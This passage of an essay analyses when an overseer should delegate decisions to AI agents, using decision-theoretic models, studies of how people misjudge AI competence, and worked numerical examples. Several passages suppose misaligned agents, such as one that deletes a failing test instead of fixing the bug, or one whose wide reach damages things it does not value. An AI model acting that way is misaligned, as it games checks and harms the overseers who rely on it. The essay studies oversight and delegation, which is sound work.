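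The same difference appears in the server example. Without a cap, an agent that takes every signal at face value has an expected loss of (1 − q)/6 + b². With a bias of 0.1, this is lower than the expected loss from renting 50 servers every day once q exceeds 0.56. An agent that ignores its signal does worse than renting 50 at any q.

A cap can make mild overconfidence harmless. An agent with q = 0.6 that behaves as if q were 0.8 has a loss of 0.0608 under a cap of 0.80, while a well-calibrated agent has a loss of 0.0611 under its own best cap. The overconfident agent goes lower on low signals, which offsets its upward bias, and the cap stops it from going too high. Self-knowledge therefore matters most when the overseer has badly overestimated the agent.

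Espitia assumes that the employer can observe an applicant's confidence exactly. This assumption is more realistic for an AI agent than for a person, because an overseer can compare the agent's stated confidence with its results over many runs.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Renting too many servers wastes a day's money, and the agent can correct the number the next morning. Some mistakes are permanent. Suppose the overseer must decide whether the agent may delete old customer records without asking. A correct deletion brings a gain G, and a wrong one does harm H. If p is the probability that a deletion is correct, letting the agent act is worth

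pG − (1 − p)H.

This is positive when p is above H/(G + H), the *break-even probability*. With G = 1, the agent must be right more than 90 percent of the time if H = 9, and more than 99 percent if H = 99.

Doctors have a version of the same rule. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed treating a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This threshold is the break-even probability with B in place of G. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), which explains the rule, adds a weight for patients who mind the harms of treatment more than the harms of the disease. An overseer who fears a scandal more than she values saved time can raise H in the same way.

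They also stress that the rule assumes the probabilities and the stakes are independent. An agent could easily violate this assumption. Suppose half the records are minor, with H = 1, and half are vital, with H = 17, so the average harm is 9. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds is worth an average of 0.5 per deletion. If it is right 99 percent of the time on minor records and 91 percent on vital ones, its average accuracy is the same but its value falls to 0.18.

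The formula also gives the loss from misjudging p: (G + H) times the distance between the agent's true p and the break-even probability. With H = 9, withholding permission from an agent that is right 98 percent of the time loses 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 per task, and giving it to an agent that is right 80 percent of the time loses 10 × 0.10 = 1.0. As H grows, the break-even probability approaches 1, so even a perfect agent is only slightly above it, while a poor one may be far below. Underestimating an agent never loses more than G, the gain the overseer gives up, but overestimating one can lose as much as H. With H = 99, trusting an agent that is right 90 percent of the time loses 9 per task, nine times the most that distrust could lose.

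This reverses the result of the server example, where refusing to delegate was the worse mistake. An agent still does better if it can tell when it would be wrong. The agent that is right 80 percent of the time loses 1.0 per task if it deletes everything it is asked to, but it would gain 0.8 per task if it could tell which fifth of its deletions would be wrong and left those records alone.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes building this rule into tests of language models. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 percent confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" scores 0. The paper notes that matching penalties to real-world harm would be impractical, since that harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. An overseer with one agent and one job can better estimate H. But if she lets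 the agent apply the threshold, she depends on its confidence being accurate. An agent that reports 92 percent confidence but is right only 80 percent of the time will go ahead and lose an average of 1 point per task.

Reducing H may be easier than improving the agent. If the company keeps backups, the only harm from a wrong deletion might be the time spent restoring the record. With H = 0.25, the break-even probability is 20 percent, so a mediocre agent is good enough.

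### A worker who can check the result

The overseer may have a third option, to delegate the task and then check the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check for errors. More effort on checking catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. Compared with the worker, the employer cares more about success and less about the worker's effort.

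In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI system 65 percent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. Handing the task over unchecked saves the worker the effort of doing it, but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which reduces the worker's expected benefit by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4. A worker who is bad at spotting errors therefore delegates when the effort saved is worth more than 1.4.

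Huang and colleagues then allow the worker to misjudge how often the AI system succeeds. By their formula, a worker who believes it succeeds 70 percent of the time delegates without checking whenever the effort saved is worth more than 0.7. If the worker believes it succeeds 60 percent of the time, that threshold rises to 2.1.

A worker who can't reliably check the AI system's work, and for whom the task requires effort worth 1, does the task by hand if they know the system succeeds 65 percent of the time. If they believe it succeeds 70 percent of the time, they hand the task over. The worker loses only 0.4 by this mistake, but the value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 4.9, below the example's acceptable minimum of 6.4. Overestimation also weakens checking, because a worker who expects 30 errors in a hundred tasks instead of 35 sees less reason to look for them.

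Underestimating an AI agent's competence can protect the employer. A worker whose effort is worth 1.75 and who can't check the agent's work would delegate if they knew its true competence, but does the task by hand if they believe it is 60 percent, which leaves the employer better off by about 2.1. When workers check well, the same underestimate can forfeit gains. Huang and colleagues find that underestimation shrinks both the gains and the losses from AI, while overestimation widens the range of workers whose output gets worse.

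Small errors of belief matter far more in Huang and colleagues' model than in the server example, where an overseer who is slightly wrong about q sets a slightly wrong cap. Their worker delegates either every task or none, so an error of 5 percentage points can change who does all the work. When they added a cost that rises with the share of work delegated, some workers delegated only part of it and the switch became more gradual, but the employer's losses remained.

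Correct beliefs would not remove all of these losses. A worker who can't check and whose effort is worth more than 1.4 will delegate even knowing that the AI system is less reliable, because the employer bears most of the consequences. A more capable AI system can make this worse by leading more such workers to delegate.

Huang and colleagues used a clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases to show how to fit the model to data. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 findings in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI system's help. The AI system alone did so in 14 cases. Its help cut the time per case by about a third. A difference of two cases is too small to support the claim that help makes work faster but less accurate, though it fits that pattern, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a test of the model.

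### When the uncertainty itself matters

An overseer is rarely sure of p, and may think the agent is probably good but might be poor. In the simplest case, only her average estimate of p matters, because the value of letting the agent act, pG − (1 − p)H, is linear in p. With H = 9, an agent known to be right 95 percent of the time and one equally likely to be right 90 or 100 percent of the time are both worth 0.5 per task.

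Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, reaches a similar result for an AI system that is reliable on some tasks and not on others. A user who can't tell which tasks are which should adopt the system whenever its average error, taken over the tasks the user actually meets, is small enough for the stakes. Gans compares the system to a bridge made of safe 2-metre spans and weak 8-metre spans in equal numbers. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 percent of the way on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres.

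Uneven competence helps a user who can see the system's weak spots before deciding whether to rely on it. When the average error is just at the limit, relying on the system for every task is worth nothing. But by Gans's formula, a user who can see the error on each task and skip those where it is too large gets about a third of the value of a perfect answer every time.

In the server example too, the overseer can be better off with an agent of uncertain competence than with one she knows to be average, if the agent knows its own competence. Suppose she thinks q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.0. If the agent knows no more than she does, its signal on any one day is correct with probability 0.6, so the problem is the same as if q were known to be 0.6, and her loss is 0.061. If the agent knows its own q, she can set the cap at 0.90. A perfect agent then makes good use of the range, a poor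 one stays between 50 and 70 servers, and her average loss falls to 0.049.

Uncertainty about an agent's competence raises the expected harm when harm grows faster than the number of errors. A support team may be able to fix a few wrong bills a day but not several hundred. Suppose harm rises with the square of the error rate. A known error rate of 10 percent then gives a harm of 0.01. If the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent, the average rate is still 10 percent, but the expected harm is 0.02. When harm grows this way, an overseer should demand higher average competence if she is less sure of it.

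#### The chance to learn first

Uncertainty also matters when the overseer can learn more before deciding. With H = 9, an agent known to be right 90 percent of the time is worth nothing on average, and she has no reason to test it further. If the agent is equally likely to be right 80 or 100 percent of the time, letting it act immediately is also worth nothing on average. But if a trial could reveal its accuracy, she could use the agent only if it is always right, which would be worth an average of 0.5 per task, before accounting for the trial itself.

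Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves a general version of this for a firm that can deploy AI now, run a limited pilot, or wait. If the firm becomes more uncertain about how good AI will be by the next period, but the expected quality stays the same, waiting and piloting are each at least as valuable as before, and the value of deploying at once does not change. But in this model, a pilot beats waiting only if what the firm learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs.

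The argument for restraint is strongest when a step is irreversible. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), restraint today preserves the option of stopping tomorrow if the technology proves too dangerous. Restraint also has drawbacks in the model, because waiting delays the benefits and some lessons come only from using the technology. An overseer can often learn both from waiting and from use by letting the agent act where mistakes are easy to reverse.

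#### One mistake, many copies

An overseer who misjudges one copy of an AI agent misjudges all of them. If gains (G) and harms (H) simply add up, a thousand copies multiply both equally, and the break-even probability stays the same. But it changes if many failures at once do more harm than the same failures spread over time.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day. If they all share the same fault, none fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. The average is ten a day in both cases. If harm rises with the square of the number of failures, the shared fault does about 90 times as much harm on average as independent failures do.

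Real copies fall somewhere in between. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.70. They used a standard formula in which N copies are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten copies were worth about 1.4. Going from 5 copies to 40 didn't improve accuracy, because with ρ = 0.70 no number of copies can be worth more than 1/0.70, or about 1.43, independent forecasters. The questions test common misconceptions, which may have made the copies' errors more alike than they would be on ordinary work.

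Using different models helps, but probably less than using different people would. Across four model families, Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Those higher correlations overstate how much the models share faults, because the paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also make similar mistakes, so an overseer may not escape the problem by buying better models.

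The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, so one fault can cause failures in several sectors at once. A single overseer can't do much about that, but she can limit her own exposure by starting the copies in stages. If ten copies work for a week before the other 990 start, a fault that shows up in that week affects ten copies instead of a thousand.

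## How well people judge what AI agents can do

An overseer can overestimate or underestimate an AI agent, and researchers have found large errors in both directions. Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while people who work with AI tools tend to overestimate how much time the tools save them. People also expect AI systems to choose as they themselves would.

### Predicting what an AI system will choose

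In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people in the United States to make nine choices with money at stake and then predict what an AI system would choose in the same situations. Participants saw the system's instructions, which told it to choose on behalf of a busy human user. They earned ten cents for each prediction within 10 percent of the average answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

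In one problem, each person had 100 tokens and could give some to a stranger, who would receive two tokens for each one given up. People gave away 29 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give away 33, but it gave away 64. Another problem was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best as a pair if both cooperate, but each does better individually by defecting. 57 percent of people cooperated, and people predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate 51 percent of the time, but it did so only 10 percent of the time.

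People therefore expected GPT-4o to be less generous than it was in the first case and more cooperative than it was in the second. In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction lay between the average human choice and GPT-4o's, but at most about a fifth of the way to GPT-4o's. In the ninth, a bet with poor odds, people expected GPT-4o to wager slightly more than they did, but it wagered much less.

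People also expected GPT-4o to share their tastes. Someone who wagered or gave away ten tokens more than average typically predicted that GPT-4o would wager or give away 3.5 to 4.9 tokens more. Everyone was predicting the same answers, so these differences can't reflect anything about GPT-4o. In a follow-up experiment, 300 new participants projected their tastes onto other people about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Newer models may behave more as people expect, but people with different tastes will still disagree about what the same system will do, so some of them will be wrong.

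Because these problems have no objectively correct answer, the experiment measured beliefs about alignment, not competence. He et al. describe two related studies of beliefs about competence. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues showed people how an agent had performed on one task and asked them to guess how it would perform on another. People did this well when the agent was human and badly when it was a language model. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect a language model to struggle with the tasks that humans find difficult. An overseer who thinks this way will trust an AI agent too much with tasks that are easy for people but hard for the agent, and too little when the reverse is true.

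Nobody in the experiment delegated anything, but He and colleagues used a model to work out how such misperceptions would affect delegation. In the model, an overseer faces a decision whose details she doesn't know. She can make a default choice, study the details, which takes effort, or hand the decision to an AI system that knows the details but has a bias of b. If she perceives only a fraction r of the bias, she expects a loss of r²b² from delegating when the actual loss is b², so she delegates too often. Their estimates of r from the experiment range from 0.08 to 0.20.

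A better-aligned system can even leave such an overseer worse off. Suppose the default choice has an expected loss of 1 and r is 0.5. If b is 2.2, she expects to lose 1.21 by delegating, so she doesn't delegate. If the developer reduces b to 1.8, she expects to lose only 0.81, so she delegates whenever she would lose more than that by studying the details. Her actual loss from delegating is 3.24, more than three times the expected loss from the default choice.

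### Underestimating progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

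The errors were largest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best AI system would solve 32 percent of them by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters expected. The best score reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI solved one in September 2026.

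Todd attributes some of these errors to the way people read low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. An overseer could make the same mistake with her own tests. If an agent's success rate on her tasks rises from 2 to 4 percent, the agent still looks useless, and she may not notice that the rate has doubled.

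Not everybody underestimated what AI could do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts about 2025 that 421 people had made for a newsletter called the AI Digest. Most had some experience in AI, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

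| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue the companies earned. Some of the Cybench error may have had little to do with how respondents judged AI competence, because many of them thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores.

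The best-known overestimate comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. According to Todd, it forecast $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

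Expertise doesn't reliably help with such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 and found that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall. This doesn't contradict Todd's finding that AI experts did better on recent questions about AI, because the tournament also covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war.

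These forecasts are about future systems, but an overseer has to judge an agent that already exists. Forecasts that underestimate the pace of progress would mislead her mainly if she set the agent's permissions once and assumed they would suit its successors.

#### When the answer key is wrong

An overseer can also underestimate an agent she has tested if her own answers to the test contain mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day. They gave the problems to several AI agents and compared the agents' final answers with the experts'.

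GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at first appeared to have failed several problems that it had solved. When the physicists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

Errors in an answer key limit how competent any agent can appear. If a tenth of the key is wrong, an agent that is always right will score 90 percent. If a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, an agent must be right 90 percent of the time to break even, so an overseer who treated the score as the agent's true accuracy would see no benefit in using a perfect agent.

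The same result could also lead a physicist who saw only the 49 correct answers to expect too much of Astra, for example that it could run a research project. All 50 problems were well-defined calculations. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a related but easier problem when the original proves too hard. They add that they couldn't measure this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

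### Overestimating the time saved

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial that compared software developers' beliefs about AI tools with the tools' actual effect on their work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

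Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Before they started, they had predicted that AI would reduce the time per task by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed that it had reduced it by 20 percent. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a reduction of 39 percent and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38 percent.

The developers were decent at estimating time in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made. This may be because a developer who finishes a task with AI learns how long it took, but not how long the same task would have taken without it.

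People can also overestimate a tool's usefulness without overestimating its competence. An AI tool may write adequate code and still save no time if the developer has to explain the task, wait for the result and clean it up. The developers in this trial had worked for an average of five years on projects that averaged over a million lines of code, so they often had knowledge that the tools lacked. Becker and colleagues thought AI could well save time on small or unfamiliar projects. METR (2025) later wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than the slowdown.

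The slowdown may have been temporary. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers about 4 percent less, although neither estimate rules out no effect. METR believes the real savings were probably larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The first group's beliefs about AI in early 2025 were wrong at the time but may have become roughly right within a year.

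In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). When asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median respondent said only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs.

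METR has reason to think that some of these answers are too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected for a known error or overcorrected.

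Large time savings on particular tasks may contribute to such impressions. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven staff members to estimate that a coding agent sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR's researcher treated these figures as a soft upper bound and thought the increase in overall productivity was much lower.

A developer who judges an AI coding agent by how quickly it produces a draft may not count the time a colleague spends correcting it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that these agents made developers more productive but also made code reviews longer and increased the share of changes that needed revision.

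People may become less impressed as they see more of these drawbacks. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year. Developers may have become better at estimating the time saved, or they may have become used to AI and forgotten how long the work took without it.

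### Whose judgement, and about what

People don't seem to generally overrate or underrate AI, and their forecasts can differ widely even for a single benchmark. The AI Digest's respondents predicted the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, about a year in advance. Todd's August 2025 forecast was lower than theirs, even though it was for a date a year later than theirs, and most of the other forecasters on Todd's panel expected even lower scores.

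How well people judge AI agents also depends on the kind of question. Benchmark scores are public, so forecasters can extend a trend and later check their predictions. There is usually no comparable record of how much time an agent saves. This might explain why the AI Digest's respondents predicted most benchmark scores well, while experienced developers misjudged tools they used every day.

Using AI more doesn't seem to correct these errors by itself. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted its choices better. In METR's first trial, developers who had already used the main AI tool slowed down about as much as the others. In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, but this could be because they use the tools better, because people who benefit more keep using them, or because they overestimate their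 gains more.

Researchers may also find it harder to establish what an agent can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. An overseer whose beliefs disagree with a test result can't always assume the test is right.

None of these studies measured how much discretion people give an agent they believe is competent. Two overseers who agree about an agent's accuracy may reasonably give it different permissions if its mistakes would harm one of them more than the other. An overseer may also give an agent more freedom than her beliefs justify because she is tired of approving its requests.

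METR's first trial came closest to observing such a decision, because developers could choose whether to use AI on tasks where it was allowed. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used AI on about 84 percent of those tasks, even though it slowed them down on average. That may still have been a reasonable choice, because some said that working with AI took less effort. Although the developers overestimated how much time the AI tools saved, they didn't trust the tools to work unchecked, and accepted fewer than 44 percent of the tools' suggestions.

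METR's 2026 survey also asked respondents what permissions they gave their agents and how they reviewed the agents' work, but METR did not have the capacity to analyse the answers. Those answers could show whether people who report larger gains from AI also supervise it less.

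## Trusting an agent with one kind of task or with every task

An overseer can trust an agent with the help pages without trusting it with the payment code. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* offers a way to decide how far to extend that trust. Whether the overseer should delegate or decide alone depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its *reach*, meaning the range of actions and situations open to it. She may be unsure about all of these. In the server example, accuracy corresponds roughly to competence, and a difference in values corresponds roughly to bias. Reach did not matter there because the overseer could have rented any number of servers that the agent could.

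### Trusting an agent with every decision

Suppose first that the agent shares the overseer's values and has the same options, so that only their beliefs differ. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, asked what she must think of its beliefs if she would hand over any decision whatever. Their answer is *total trust*. Whenever she learns that the agent's estimate of some quantity is at least t, her own estimate must also become at least t. With E_O for the overseer's expectation and E_A for the agent's, the condition is

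E_O[X | E_A[X] ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

X could be the hours that a change to the code will save, or the number of customers it will affect.

To see why she needs total trust before delegating every decision, suppose the agent estimates that a change will save either 10 hours or none. When its estimate is 10, she expects the change to save only 8. The agent must then choose between making the change and a certain saving of 9 hours. It will make the change whenever its estimate is 10, and she expects to lose an hour each time. She would do better to take the certain saving herself, so she should not delegate this decision.

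Total trust is also enough to ensure that the overseer never expects to do better by deciding alone. An agent that is certain of its own beliefs always expects the option it picks to be at least as good as any option she could name in advance. Its estimate of how much her option would beat its own is therefore never above zero. If she totally trusts the agent, her estimate isn't above zero either. Dorst and colleagues proved that the equivalence also holds for agents that are unsure of their own expertise.

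An overseer can totally trust an agent without copying its opinions. In one of their examples, the overseer thinks two possibilities equally likely. The agent will be 90 percent confident of the first if the first is true, and 80 percent confident of the second if the second is true. When the overseer learns that the agent is 90 percent confident of the first, she becomes certain of it. She is now more confident than the agent, but she would still rather let it decide than decide unaided.

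Some weaker kinds of trust are not enough to justify delegating. Dorst and colleagues describe an overseer who trusts an expert's probability for every yes-or-no question but would still expect to lose by delegating. She gives three possibilities probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent, and a bet pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. She expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. Whatever the expert turns out to believe, it expects to gain at least 0.3, so it always takes the bet. To justify delegating, she must trust the expert's estimates of amounts, such as the bet's payoff, as well as its probabilities.

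A better average test score isn't enough for total trust either. In another of their cases, she expects the expert to beat her on every question by the Brier score, a standard measure of squared forecast error. But when she learns that the expert is at least 90 percent confident of a particular event, she is only 80 percent confident of it. The expert would pay 85 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the event happens, but she should refuse it. An overseer who knows that AI agents tend to overestimate their own success is in the same position, so she can't totally trust them.

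### When the agent's values may differ

The requirement is stricter when the agent and the overseer have different values. According to the main theorem in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, the overseer should be willing to delegate every decision only if she would agree with the agent's preferences after learning exactly what it believes and values. If she would then prefer one action to another, the agent must prefer it too. Whenever the agent thinks one event is more likely than another, she must also come to think it at least as likely as the other.

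The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, is certain of its own beliefs and values, and might choose either of two actions when it is indifferent between them. It also assumes that there are two actions with guaranteed results, one of which the overseer prefers to the other. The proof relies most on *richness*, the premise that any two actions can be combined into a third, which is to do one if some event has occurred and the other if it has not.

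Suppose the agent might be of a type that would rather delete a failing test than fix the bug. Richness implies that there is a decision that matters only if the agent is of that type, and that such an agent would then choose between deleting the test and fixing the bug. Delegating this decision can only make the overseer worse off. A single disagreement with one possible type of agent is therefore enough to rule out delegating every decision.

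The theorem makes no distinction between a disagreement worth one cent and a disaster, so it doesn't measure how much she would lose. Also, few real jobs include decisions that depend on what type of agent is making them. The theorem is a good reason not to promise to accept whatever an agent decides, but a weak argument against giving the agent a broad, ordinary job.

An example about rain shows how much it helps to narrow the range of decisions. The overseer thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain, and someone will offer her a bet that costs x and returns 1 if it rains. The agent's probability of rain is either 60 or 40 percent. She thinks the agent is so underconfident that she would be certain of rain if she learned its probability was 60 percent, and certain of no rain if she learned it was 40 percent.

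If the price x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent buys the bet only when she would expect it to win. At a price of 0.5, delegating is worth 0.25 to her on average, while deciding alone is worth nothing. Below 0.4 the agent always buys and above 0.6 it never does, which is what she would do alone. She should therefore delegate whatever the price is.

They still disagree about some bets. At a price of 0.9, she would want to buy if she knew that the agent's probability was 60 percent, but the agent would refuse. The refusal does no harm, because without the agent's information she would have refused too. But if there is another bet at the same price that is valid only if the agent's probability is 60 percent, she would buy it unaided and expect to gain 0.05, while the agent would turn it down. Richness adds conditional actions of this sort, and once this one is available, she should no longer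 delegate every decision.

### Trusting an agent with one kind of decision

Most trust is limited to particular questions. Dorst and colleagues note that people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Trust about a single question covers only the quantities that its answer settles. An overseer who would delegate every decision about a question must totally trust the agent on it. Dorst and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that an overseer who totally trusts the agent on a question would also delegate every decision about it.

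An overseer who knows roughly which decisions will come up can require even less of the agent, because she can compare average results and let good decisions make up for bad ones. In the first example in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Whoever is in charge can open it and take the contents, or leave it shut and get nothing. An overseer deciding alone opens it, because the contents average 2.

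The agent has better information than the overseer because it first learns one value that the box does not contain. But it is equally likely to value every opened box at 4 more than she does or at 3 less. An agent with the same information and the overseer's values would open the box unless it had ruled out the 8, and would earn her 28/12 on average. The overeager type, which adds 4, opens the box whatever it learns, and earns her 24/12 on average. The reluctant type, which subtracts 3, opens the box only if it has ruled out the −5, and earns her 22/12 on average.

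Delegating is therefore worth 23/12 on average, compared with 24/12 for deciding alone. The agent's information adds 4/12, but its different values take away 5/12, so she should decide alone, though the difference is small.

The paper reaches the same conclusion but gives scores of −11/12 for delegating and −24/12 for deciding alone, where lower is better. These scores make the gap look much wider than it is. The scoring rule counts a missed prize twice, once as a loss and again as a gain the agent failed to make. The printed total also contains an arithmetic error. The figure of 23/12 comes from adding up the payoffs in the paper's list of 12 cases.

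In a second example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so an overseer acting alone would leave it shut. The agent again learns one amount that is not in the box, but it cares about the square root of each sum. It treats losing $400 as 4 times as bad as losing $25, while the overseer considers it 16 times as bad. This agent would earn her an average of about $23 per box, and an agent with her values and the same information would earn her about $29. The misalignment loses her about $6 per box, but she should still delegate because she would earn nothing by leaving the box shut.

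That changes if the agent charges more than $23. The paper sets the fee at $50 and concludes that she should still delegate. But the payoffs it lists, which include the fee only when the agent opens the box, average about −$2, so she should leave the box shut at that price.

### How reach changes the comparison

An agent may also face decisions that its overseer would not. A person looking for a bug might check the few files she knows, while a coding agent can search every file and run commands she would never have thought of.

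In the paper's example, the overseer can open three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the third shut, so if each box is equally likely to come up, she earns 0.67 on average. An agent with the same beliefs and values can open those three boxes and two more, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. It earns an average of 1.9 across all five, so she should delegate to it even though it chooses no better than she does.

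A small extension of this example, not in the paper, shows that an agent's access to more boxes can outweigh its misalignment. Suppose the agent values every opened box at 3 more than the overseer does, so it also opens the third box. With access to only her three boxes, it would earn her 0.11 and she should decide alone, but with access to all five it would earn her 1.57 and she should delegate.

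The agent's reach can just as easily do harm. If opening the fifth box also causes 100 worth of damage to something the agent doesn't care about, the agent will still open it, and the average falls to about −18. An overseer working alone could not have done that damage. According to the paper, even an agent trying to minimise her payoffs would be worth using if its worst option were better for her than her own best one. In practice, she would have to be sure that the agent had no worse options.

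An overseer can use permissions to limit some of an agent's access and leave the rest. For example, an agent that can read every file but edit only a separate copy can still search widely, with fewer ways to do damage.

### Competence that varies from task to task

Trusting an agent with one kind of task is harder when the overseer can't tell which tasks are of the same kind. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

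In Gans's model, tasks are points on a line. The agent knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. In a gap of length L between known points, its expected squared error is small near either end, rises to L/4 at the midpoint, and averages L/6. A delegated task is worth 1 minus the ratio of this error to the overseer's *tolerance*, which is low if mistakes are serious or hard to check. A task she doesn't delegate is worth 0, so she should delegate only the tasks where the expected squared error is below her tolerance.

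An overseer who knows only the average error has to delegate every task or none. The table, calculated from Gans's formulas, compares the value per task when she delegates everything with the value when she delegates only the tasks within her tolerance. A perfect answer is worth 1.

| Average error | Value of delegating every task | Value of delegating only tasks within tolerance | Share of tasks within tolerance |
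|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the tolerance | −1.00 | 0.18 | 35% |
| Equal to the tolerance | 0 | 0.34 | 62% |
| Half the tolerance | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |

If the agent's average error is twice her tolerance, she will reject it and miss out on 0.18 per task. If the error is half her tolerance, she will delegate everything and lose only 0.05 compared with choosing task by task. Knowing which tasks are safe is most valuable when the agent is barely good enough for general use. This is why Gans finds that mandatory human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough, rather than terrible or perfect.

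Real tasks fall more often in the long gaps between known points, so a benchmark with one question per topic can understate the average error. In Gans's model, the true average is twice what such a benchmark would show, though that factor depends on the assumption that the known points are scattered at random. A company that relied on the benchmark might therefore adopt an agent whose true average error was almost twice its tolerance. If it then delegated every task, it would lose nearly 1 per task, as the table shows.

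#### Requiring strong evidence

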